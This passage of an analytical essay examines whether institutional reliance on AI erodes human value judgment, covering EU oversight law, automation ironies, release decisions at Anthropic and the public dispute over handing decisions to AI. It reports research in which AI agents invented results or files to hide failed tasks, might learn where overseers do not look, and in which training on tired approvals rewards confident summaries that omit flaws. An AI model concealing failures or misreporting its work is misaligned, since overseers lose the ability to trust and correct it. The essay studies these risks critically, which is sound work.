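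Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. The mathematics alone does not make this a loss of human control, since concluding that AI is in charge also requires assuming that the remaining coalition consists of AI systems. Under the usual definition, one human dictator would fit the description, as would a panel of five people who act only when they all agree, because the whole panel is the only coalition that can decide.

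One also has to assume that nobody controls the AI systems. If the panel wrote the model's instructions and can change them, the model's rejections follow the panel's own rule. If a vendor wrote them and the panel cannot change them, the vendor has gained power over the panel. Counting the AI as a member of the coalition does not distinguish these cases.

Boudreaux gives three reasons the loss could be permanent: AI systems might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. The second reason comes close to assuming that unused judgment decays, so the model cannot be evidence that it does. None of the three reasons applied to federal judges in 2005. The Supreme Court had the authority to make the sentencing grid advisory, the judges could still disagree with it, and they could depart from it without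 dismantling it.

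## What oversight of AI requires from human judgment

When the sentencing grid became advisory, federal judges could still recognize a sentence that was too long. The argument's fourth premise is that overseeing AI requires the same kind of judgment. Some parts of oversight do, but others mostly require attention and technical knowledge.

### The tasks of oversight

Suppose a county uses an AI system to decide which applicants get emergency housing. An overseer can catch errors such as a misread payslip with patience and arithmetic, without judging who deserves a home. Oversight is harder when the system writes text because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, long text often has no single correct version to check it against. If a summary states that a mother "refused help" when she had asked the caseworker to come back another day, the overseer must decide whether the wording is unfair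 enough to count as an error.

Someone also has to decide what risk is acceptable. An engineer can find that the system wrongly turns away 2 percent of families in danger, but deciding whether that rate is tolerable is a value judgment, like the choice of F and M for a court.

Deciding what a system for allocating housing should aim at is mostly a value judgment. The system could favor the families who have waited longest, those in most danger, or those most likely to keep a tenancy.

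To stop the system, an overseer needs technical skill, authority and a view about when to do it. A needless stop delays everyone's application, while a faulty system left running turns away more families. If F is the harm from a needless stop and M is the harm from leaving a faulty system on, she should stop the system once she thinks the chance that it has gone seriously wrong has reached F/(F + M). If M is nine times F, that threshold is 10 percent. If she waits until she is 90 percent sure, she is treating a needless stop as nine times as bad as leaving a faulty system on.

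An overseer who could not make value judgments could still catch many errors. But she could not say what risk is acceptable or what the system is for, and she would have no good way to decide when to stop it.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in policing, in courts and in public bodies' decisions about benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. When a system identifies someone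 remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

Most of these abilities serve to catch errors and stop the system. The power to disregard an output leaves room for value judgment, because an official can decide that a recommendation is accurate but still wrong for a particular family. However, Article 14 covers risks from using a system as intended or misusing it in foreseeable ways. It does not require the overseer to judge whether the system's purpose is good. Other parts of the Act ban some purposes, and Article 9 leaves it mainly to the developer to judge which remaining risks are acceptable. An overseer in a benefits office would therefore supervise a system after other people had decided its purpose and which risks to accept.

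The requirement about over-reliance may also achieve little. In the trial Sánchez describes, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's bad advice, so knowing about automation bias does not prevent it.

Article 14's obligations do not apply yet, so nobody can say how well it works. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. Under the amending regulation, the obligations will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

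### Policies that rely on a human in the loop

Many other governments have also made human oversight their main protection against bad algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can satisfy such a rule by having a clerk approve each decision without reading it. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and ten of these concern the risk scores used in American criminal justice and Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that the overseer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and avoid depending on it.

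Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what AI oversight policies require. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges do disagree with risk scores, but often in ways that lead to more detention or widen racial gaps.

He also concludes that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human overseer makes a flawed tool look safe and lets its vendor blame whoever used it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that a commercial risk score was imperfect, but allowed judges to consider it in sentencing because they had discretion over how to use it. Allegheny County's human services department argued that its tool had few if any unintended bad effects because its workers were willing to use their own discretion.

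Allegheny County is also the best counterexample because, as Green acknowledges, its call workers overrode many faulty scores. His evidence mostly predates language models and mostly tests whether people improve on an algorithm's predictions. More recently, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that people and AI often do worse together than the better of the two does alone, though the largest analysis of such experiments mainly covers older and simpler systems.

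Green's conclusion is also limited to what he calls "human oversight", a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular output. He wants more of the scrutiny to happen in legislatures and public hearings, before an agency adopts the tool, and he does not claim that people there are unable to judge what an algorithm is for.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Long before most of these policies existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this sort of oversight is hard. She considered an operator who monitors an automated industrial plant and takes over when something goes wrong. His skills fade because he rarely runs the plant by hand, but taking over when it is behaving strangely requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them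 manually, and that later operators would never have those skills.

Watching is also difficult, because even a highly motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Plant managers can install an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control.

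Another of Bainbridge's ironies, which bears more directly on value judgment, is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow the calculations in time, so he can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", since the operator has no reason to trust his own view over the computer's.

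Engineers at a chemical plant can define an acceptable temperature in advance, but nobody can fully define an acceptable housing decision that way, because new cases keep raising considerations that the rules did not anticipate. Officials who cannot check a system's calculations may still see that its decision is cruel to a family. The checking left to them is therefore the part that most needs value judgment. However, Bainbridge wrote about controlling machinery and diagnosing faults, so her argument does not establish that value judgment fades in the same way.

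Bainbridge thought that a plant that could fail within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When a system can fail that fast, people have to weigh the risk before they switch it on, since they will have no time to do it later.

### When overseeing an agent weakens the overseer

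AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make the operator's position worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the abilities the job requires.

They argue that somebody has to supervise an agent while it runs, because developers can't list in advance everything it might do, such as deleting a file, spending money or publishing private data. But the agent produces plans, reasoning and records faster than a person can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. After dozens of harmless requests, the person approves the next one without much thought. She also does less of the underlying work herself. Over time she understands less of what the agent is doing and becomes less able to notice when it goes wrong.

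The damage could then spread to later models, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a flawed plan and can describe it frankly or in a confident summary that leaves out the problems. When the overseer is alert, she approves the plan 10 percent of the time after the frank description and 20 percent after the confident one. When she is tired, she approves it 40 and 90 percent of the time. Training on her approvals therefore favors the confident summary by 10 percentage points when she is alert and by 50 when she is tired. The next model would write confident summaries more often, and its overseers would find even less to question.

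Overseers' fatigue can affect the values a model learns as well as the errors they miss. If a tired overseer approves a plan that saves money by exposing tenants' private details, the developer may record her approval as evidence that people accept that trade-off, and the next model could learn a preference that nobody holds.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. A developer could weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the overseer had paid attention. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on some shaky evidence that AI use weakens thinking, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues point out that the study had only 54 participants and that other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis. They add that earlier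 tools do not fit the pattern well, since calculators generally improved students' mathematical skills.

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They respond that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorize. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Their claim about tired people approving requests is better supported than their claim about lasting decline, and institutions can deal with tiredness more easily.

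### What an error count leaves out

The number of errors left after human review depends heavily on how well reviewers check. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors miss 20. If their attention declines and they catch only 30 percent, they miss 35.

Reviewers can also add errors. Suppose they wrongly overturn 2 percent of the 950 correct decisions, or 19 cases. The good reviewers then finish with 39 wrong decisions, still fewer than the system's 50. The weaker reviewers finish with 54, so the office would have done better without them. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied were in roughly this position.

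These figures depend on what the office counts as an error. Suppose the system sorts reports about children by the chance that the authorities will remove them from home, as Douglas County's does, and that 100 of the 1,000 children come to school hungry because their families' benefits have stopped. These children are unlikely to be removed, so the system correctly gives them low scores and the reviewers correctly agree. The office therefore doesn't count them among its 20 or 35 errors, and catching every error would not help them.

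Finding the problem requires asking whether removal was the right thing to predict. Britain's liver score had a similar flaw in its five-year limit, and patients were the first to object. Ji observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates a system, although the person affected may be the one who needs to question it.

An institution that judges its oversight by error counts may conclude that the oversight is working even after the institution has lost the ability to question its aims. Error counts are still useful, because if an office wrongly refuses housing to 35 families a month, having well-reasoned aims does not help those families.

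### Deciding whether to release a model

Whether to release a new model is one of the most consequential oversight decisions AI developers make. They test what the model can do, including dangerous things, and compare the results with limits they set in advance. These results become hard to interpret when models get nearly everything right. According to Margondai and colleagues, leading models score above 90 percent on a popular test of general knowledge, but 6.5 percent of its questions have errors in the question or the answer key. A model that knew everything might therefore score only about 93 or 94 percent, and a difference of a point or two near that level would mean very little. A test of dangerous abilities has the same weakness once every new model passes it, because it can't distinguish a model that is just capable enough to pass from one that is far more capable.

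Anthropic's safety policy required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule it out, according to the system card (the company's published report on the model's tests). Anthropic instead relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

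The employees knew what the work involved, so they were well placed to make this prediction. But somebody at Anthropic then had to decide that their answers were good enough evidence to act on, which is the kind of value judgment Rudner described. If 17 percent of similar employees believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5 percent of the time. Someone who thought a mistaken release would be a minor embarrassment could accept that uncertainty, while someone who feared a catastrophe would ask for more evidence. The employees also worked for the company that wanted to sell the model, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion.

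More recent models have made release decisions harder. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said increasingly capable internal models had led employees to question whether some systems could be released safely at all. Any good tests the two companies still have evidently haven't resolved these employees' doubts.

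### Are the overseers the people who lose the skill?

A critic could accept that oversight needs value judgment but deny that institutions' use of AI threatens that judgment. On this view, a housing official may stop thinking about who needs a home most, but the legislators, auditors and safety researchers who oversee AI are different people with different habits.

This objection is strongest for decisions about aims. A legislator debating whether a housing system should favor families in danger does not follow its scores all day, and nothing suggests that she will reason worse because a clerk does. The federal judges could still reject a sentencing range even though they used the grid constantly, so someone who never uses a tool should be even less likely to lose the capacity for judgment.

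It is weaker for overseeing individual decisions, because the law often gives that job to people who work with the system every day. With AI agents, the person who asks for the work usually also approves each step. AI companies may ask employees who use a model in their own research to judge what it can do, as Anthropic did. These employees may know the model better than anyone, but they are also the most likely to have come to depend on it.

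Overseers who keep their distance from a system also need its users to tell them what is going wrong. Colleen Taylor could warn the head of her department about Robodebt because she worked on the debts and recognized that they were unjust. If caseworkers stopped noticing such injustices, even a legislator with excellent judgment might never learn of them. Casework can also prepare people for oversight. An auditor who began as a caseworker will find it easier to recognize a cruel rule, provided she learned something from the work.

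### Could AI do the overseeing?

If people are bad at monitoring AI, institutions could have AI systems check one another. A second system doesn't get bored, can read every step an agent takes, and may detect a false payslip that a tired official would miss. In the invented example, an AI evaluator that caught 90 percent of the 50 errors would miss 5, while the good human reviewers would miss 20. Even Mitchell and colleagues want machines to check whatever requires no judgment, and they suggest that "guardian agents" could warn people when their oversight is getting worse.

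Using AI to evaluate other AI systems works well for routine errors and may leave people more time for harder questions. But it raises Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm is broken. An evaluator similar to the system it checks may make the same mistakes, so the errors it misses could be the ones that matter most. Agents can also conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which agents invented results or files when they could not complete a task, and they worry that an agent might learn where its overseer is unlikely to look. An AI evaluator could check more places than a person could, but somebody would still have to find out how often it missed concealed failures.

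Developers have an extra reason for caution because they may use AI to build and test the next generation of AI. Castro reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said this is a case where companies may need to slow down or stop if people cannot supervise it adequately.

An AI evaluator also needs a standard to judge against. If the county asks it whether each child's predicted risk of removal is correct, it will approve the predictions for the 100 hungry children, just as the human reviewers did. The county could ask a broader question, such as whether the system is neglecting anyone who needs help. A good language model might well point out the hungry children, perhaps sooner than the staff would. Someone would then have to decide whether the county should change what it predicts and take caseworkers away from other families. AI evaluators can supply much of the evidence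 for that decision, but human value judgment is still needed unless people let AI make the decision too.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people think it would eventually be right to leave value judgments to AI, because it may come to judge values better than people do. This became a public argument in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more intelligent than people).

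The case for handing decisions to AI starts from results. If AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping humans in charge would lead to avoidable deaths, and people who insisted on it would need a very good reason. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills quoted Amodei as having said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in safety-critical cases. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

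Leaders of rival companies objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On this view, a society that lets something else choose its future has lost something important even if the choices are good.

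Amodei rejected Axios's account of his views on the day it appeared. According to Castro, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which might speed up some decisions but would not be worth the loss of self-determination. He also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In his view, his rivals were building the same kinds of products as Anthropic while using phrases about human control to position themselves. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

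Williams (2026) does not accept his answer. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Some people expect a handover without wanting one. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI describes a "silent consensus" in the industry, based on a belief that AI control is inevitable rather than good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with someone at a large AI company who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed.

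The public positions of Amodei and Altman are closer than the argument implies, since both want people to keep control of government and both sell systems that do more and more work unaided. The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to apply. A system that completes the task of assigning emergency housing also determines which families a county puts first. Designing a cancer drug can involve deciding how much pain is worth a few more months of life. If institutions hand over thousands of such tasks to any company's AI, they may also hand over many value judgments without ever deciding to let AI govern.

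The comparison with self-driving cars works because almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, so anyone can count them. Value judgments have no similar count. If an AI system recommended housing single men ahead of families, and officials disagreed, the disagreement alone would not show whether the system or the officials were wrong. The system might be correcting an old prejudice or making a serious mistake.

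People can sometimes recognize better judgment than their own, as when a friend's advice makes someone see a quarrel differently. An AI system could earn trust similarly, by giving reasons that people come to accept after thinking them over and hearing the best replies. It might also treat defendants of different races more consistently than Virginia's judges did. AI judging values better than people do is therefore a serious possibility. But people would need practice in weighing reasons themselves to tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones. They would need the same ability to decide which decisions to hand over to AI and, later, whether to take any back.

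## Ways of keeping human judgment in use

A tool that works well gives its users few occasions to weigh reasons themselves, so an institution that wants them to stay in practice has to create some. Researchers have run many experiments on how to stop people from following a tool's wrong answers, but far fewer on how to keep them from losing skill. Most ideas for keeping value choices visible are still proposals.

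### Judging before seeing the score

A county can ask officials to write down their own view before they see the score, as Douglas County does with its teams. Psychologists call this a "cognitive forcing function", an interruption that makes people think before they accept an answer. Hospitals were already using others, such as checklists and a pause before a final diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such interruptions on 199 people online. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the other three, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

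When the AI was wrong, the interruptions cut the share of people who followed it from 64 to 48 percent and raised the share who chose correctly from 8 to 27 percent. But people without AI got 49 percent of the same questions right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the interruptions made almost no difference across all questions, apparently because they also made people less willing to follow the AI when it was right.

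People who liked and trusted a version more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so staff may ask their manager to remove the version that best protects them from the AI's mistakes. The interruptions were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't.

Tests on medical decisions have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system was 96 percent accurate, then steadily lowered its accuracy from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to zero on the last ten. Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the system's. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were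 right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the system's answer first. Their first answers had not become less accurate, so they must have changed correct answers to match the system's wrong ones. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had got worse.

Doctors' first answers could still protect patients if somebody else looked at them. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They will disagree with the system in 30 percent of cases if it is 90 percent accurate, and in 75 percent if it is always wrong. A doctor might not notice the change, but a hospital that compared all its doctors' first answers with the system's would see disagreement more than double. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than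 busy doctors to spot such a failure, and that judging first may help doctors keep their skill even if it doesn't improve today's diagnosis.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but then gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own, whether or not it was better. Time pressure strengthened this effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forced interruptions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing a language model's output, but leaves open whether judging first could backfire by making people attached to a bad first guess.

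Institutions can keep people from changing good answers by never showing them the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If the two disagree, a second person decides the case.

Suppose people are right in 70 percent of cases and the AI in 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both will be right in 56, only the AI in 24, only the person in 14, and neither in 6. In the data that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people who disagreed with advice switched to it 34 percent of the time when it was correct and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, a person with advice would get about 75 cases right. If a second person who is right 70 percent of the time settled the 38 disagreements instead, the total would be about 83.

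The real gain was smaller, averaging 4.45 percentage points over 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and predictions of rearrest. Berger and colleagues calculated it by combining answers people had already given, so nobody has yet seen how staff would behave under this method at work. The method needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. It also does about 12 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI is wrong, because the second person often makes the same mistake.

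The method is useful for value judgments because a person judges every case unaided. But it closes a case as soon as the person and the AI agree. If both assess only whether a hungry child is likely to be removed from home, they may agree that the risk is low, leaving the child without help. The method also counts the AI's output as a vote on what matters. A county might do better to have two caseworkers discuss the family when the person and the AI disagree.

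### A prediction without a recommendation

An institution can also show its staff a prediction without advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some got advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men.

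When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians followed it often enough that their odds of calling them became about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, neither clinicians nor the other participants showed this bias. Clinicians still gave some weight to an unbiased model's flags, so they were not simply ignoring flags.

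This is good evidence that wording matters, and it fits what happened in Kentucky, where a recommendation changed bail decisions although the score stayed the same. The drawback is that people will also follow good advice less often. A prediction without a recommendation can still distort how people weigh a trade-off, as Green and Chen found with loans. A language model's summary may also steer readers toward a decision through the details it includes, even if the model's instructions forbid recommendations.

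### Practice without the tool

Airline pilots have deliberately practised working without automation for longer than any other group. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that pilots turn off the autopilot and fly by hand when their workload was low, according to NBAA (2013), a business aviation association. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reported that the agency had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA issued another alert, *SAFO 17007* (2017). Werfelman (2017) explains that the agency wanted airlines to encourage manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, and to let crews judge when it was safe.

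These were recommendations, as was the advice on manual flying in FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). The agency later drew up a questionnaire, FAA's *SAFO Survey for Training*, to learn what airlines had done about the 2017 alert. There is also less evidence that the practice works than its long history suggests. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory, reports a survey of 5,650 respondents whose overall view was that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. The survey collected informed opinion and did not measure anyone's flying. The simulator study by Casner and colleagues suggests that pilots should practice navigating and diagnosing faults at least as much as steering.

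Mitchell and colleagues propose similar exercises for people who oversee AI agents, along with rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. The evidence on rotation from the colonoscopy studies is mixed, since unaided detection fell in Poland but did not fall in Japan. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that switching back and forth causes lapses of attention, a few weeks without the tool might be better practice than a few patients a day without it.

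Newcomers have no earlier skill to maintain, so they need something different. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* recommends giving them hard cases and suggests that some offices set aside a period for new staff to learn the work without AI. A county could have new caseworkers judge routine files without the software for their first six months, even if the software could sort them faster. This would cost money every year, and nobody seems to have tested whether six months is enough.

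### Who bears the cost of practice?

If AI helps doctors find disease, a doctor who sometimes works without it to keep up her skills may harm those patients for the benefit of others. Suppose the software finds a dangerous growth in 3 more patients out of every 100, and a doctor who examines 400 people a year switches it off for 40 of them. She will miss about 1.2 growths a year that she would have found with it. Suppose also that the software breaks down for 8 of her patients a year, and that without practice she would miss 6 more growths per 100 patients during a breakdown. Practice then prevents about 0.5 missed growths a year. On these invented numbers, practice harms more patients than it protects, unless it also makes her better at catching what the software misses on ordinary days.

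Passengers bear much less risk when a pilot practices flying by hand, because she can choose a calm day, has a colleague beside her, and can turn the autopilot back on. Hospitals can copy part of this. A radiologist can read a scan alone and then have the software check it before anyone tells the patient the result, which takes only extra time. This is harder in a colonoscopy, because the doctor might have to go back and look again.

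Simulation lets doctors practice without risk to patients. An endoscopist, for example, could search recorded examinations for growths that the software or a laboratory has already confirmed. But the evidence on training doctors this way to avoid reasoning errors is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about common thinking errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, and another study in which similar training did not help medical students. Both studies tested people on invented cases, so neither shows that the training benefits real patients.

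Value judgment may be easier to practice safely than diagnosis. A caseworker can see an accurate prediction and still decide for herself whether it justifies a visit, so the county needs to withhold only the recommendation. Closed files also make good training cases. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour sessions in which groups of up to seven people work through a realistic case, choose what to do, and defend their choice and the trade-offs they accepted to the other groups. In one exercise, a chatbot user who has asked for privacy begins to panic, and the group discusses whether the chatbot should alert a parent or doctor. The exercises have no single correct answer. One finding from pilot sessions was that participants had trouble connecting a specific problem to a general principle. A controlled trial could test whether people who attend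 the sessions judge new cases better.

A simulated file leaves out much of what makes the work difficult, such as people who cry, lie or call a newspaper. Caseworkers would also need to judge some real families without seeing the recommendation, under a supervisor who can see it and step in.

### Keeping value choices visible

Even with practice, staff can't question a threshold they don't know about, so a county could publish each threshold with the reason for it, in words a parent can understand. It might state that it visits families when the chance of serious harm is at least 20 percent, and that it therefore treats missing a child in danger as four times as bad as making an unnecessary visit. The county should also state who chose the threshold, which harm the tool predicts, and when those people will reconsider both.

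Leaders can state such a ratio openly, as Philadelphia's probation department did. Many would rather not, because once a child is hurt in a family with a 19 percent risk, an opponent can accuse them of having planned for it. Publication can also achieve little, as with the Dutch rule on childcare benefits.

Exception panels let an institution keep a rule while still having someone consider each case individually, as the American board that hears appeals against MELD scores does. That board's history suggests that a county's panel should publish anonymous summaries of its decisions, so that similar families get similar treatment, and that someone should check every year whether the panel's exceptions have become too generous. It also suggests that the county should change the rule when the panel keeps granting the same exception.

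A panel normally sees only people who ask for its help, and they may be better educated or more persistent than those who don't. So the county could also send it a few randomly chosen cases that nobody has complained about. If ordinary caseworkers took turns on the panel, they too would get practice judging unusual cases. The main drawbacks are staff time and delay, so a child in immediate danger should never have to wait for a meeting. No study has compared panels with and without these features.

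Requiring written reasons takes fewer resources, but many institutions require them only when someone departs from the tool, as Polish job centers did. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this kind of situation mathematically. The decision-maker knows something that the algorithm does not, but faces a penalty for departing from its recommendation. The penalty makes her follow the recommendation more often, so less of what she knows affects the decision.

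If officials had to give a reason for following the score as well as for overriding it, both choices would take the same effort. The model supports this idea only indirectly, but a field trial would be easy to run. The most likely failure is that staff paste in "score consistent with file" every time, or have a language model write a more impressive reason. An official with five minutes per family also can't write two thoughtful paragraphs. An office could instead pick one in twenty decisions at random, whether or not the official followed the score, and ask for a proper explanation the same day.

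### Noticing a decline

Institutions could take all these steps and still lose judgment, so they need a way to detect the loss. Šucha proposes a "dependency index" based on the gap between what staff can do with a system and without it. He has not tested the index, and the size of the gap alone could be misleading.

| | With the tool | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 | 70 | 10 |
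| Later, with a better tool | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Later, with weaker staff | 70 | 60 | 10 |

In this invented example, the gap doubles when staff have lost no skill and stays the same when they have become worse, so an institution should look mainly at unaided performance over time, on cases of similar difficulty. Šucha also wants institutions to decide in advance which tasks AI may take over and which judgments it must never quietly replace. For example, he considers AI safe for screening sources but not for drafting the options in a minister's briefing.

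*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* proposes a capacity impact statement, which does not include a score. Before adopting a tool, an institution records which practice will change and who is responsible for it, what ability the old practice developed, who needs that ability, how staff will continue to exercise it, and what would trigger a review. For the child-welfare office, the ability might be recognizing when a family with a low risk score still needs help. Staff might exercise it by discussing ten low-scoring files a month, and the office might hold a review if nobody proposes helping any of those families for two months. This is also only a proposal, and its author worries that such statements could become an empty compliance exercise. That seems likely if the person who wants to buy the tool also writes the statement.

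Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating it depends on. A county could test this with a week-long drill in which one team handles new reports without scores, while a separate group watches the scores and intervenes if a child seems to be in danger. During the drill, the county's leaders should also choose a new threshold and explain it, because a full recovery includes being able to decide what the tool should do as well as process files by hand.

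Mitchell and colleagues suggest more continuous monitoring. A manager could check whether people approve an agent's plans faster as the plans get more complicated, or plant known errors and see who catches them. Planted errors give direct evidence of how well people are checking, and someone who misses several may need a break or more training. But an error such as a wrong date tests attention. To test value judgment, the manager would have to plant a recommendation that is factually correct but neglects something the county cares about, then make sure nobody acts on it.

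### Checking judgment without scoring it

This monitoring could repeat the problem it is supposed to detect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers might use the data to rate employees, and that Goodhart's law applies. If the county rewards caseworkers for mentioning many considerations, they will mention the grandmother next door whether or not she matters to the case. If it publishes an annual "judgment score", its leaders may fall into value capture, wanting a higher score more than better decisions.

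It would help if the county tested only a sample of staff, changed the cases each time, kept the results out of decisions about pay, and dropped any measure that people have learned to satisfy without thinking. The county would still need numbers to detect slow changes across hundreds of staff, since each supervisor sees only a few.

A child welfare office could also use a check that produces no number. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* recommends that students defend their work aloud and respond to an objection they have not seen before. Caseworkers could do something similar. Once a month, a caseworker would explain one of her recent decisions, chosen at random, to two colleagues and a parent who had once been investigated. They would ask what she had considered and rejected, and whether her decision would change if one fact, such as the child's age, were different. Afterwards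 they would write down anything the office should do differently, including changes to the threshold, but would not grade her.

Such a conversation would reveal things a form would miss, for example that she had never thought about how the family would experience the visit. It would also give her practice. It could still go wrong, because confident speakers sound wiser than they are and junior staff may not want to criticize a senior colleague. People outside the room would have to take the participants' word for what they heard, much as Parliament took the word of Victorian actuaries. The county could reduce that problem by letting the parent publish a dissent, with the family's details removed.
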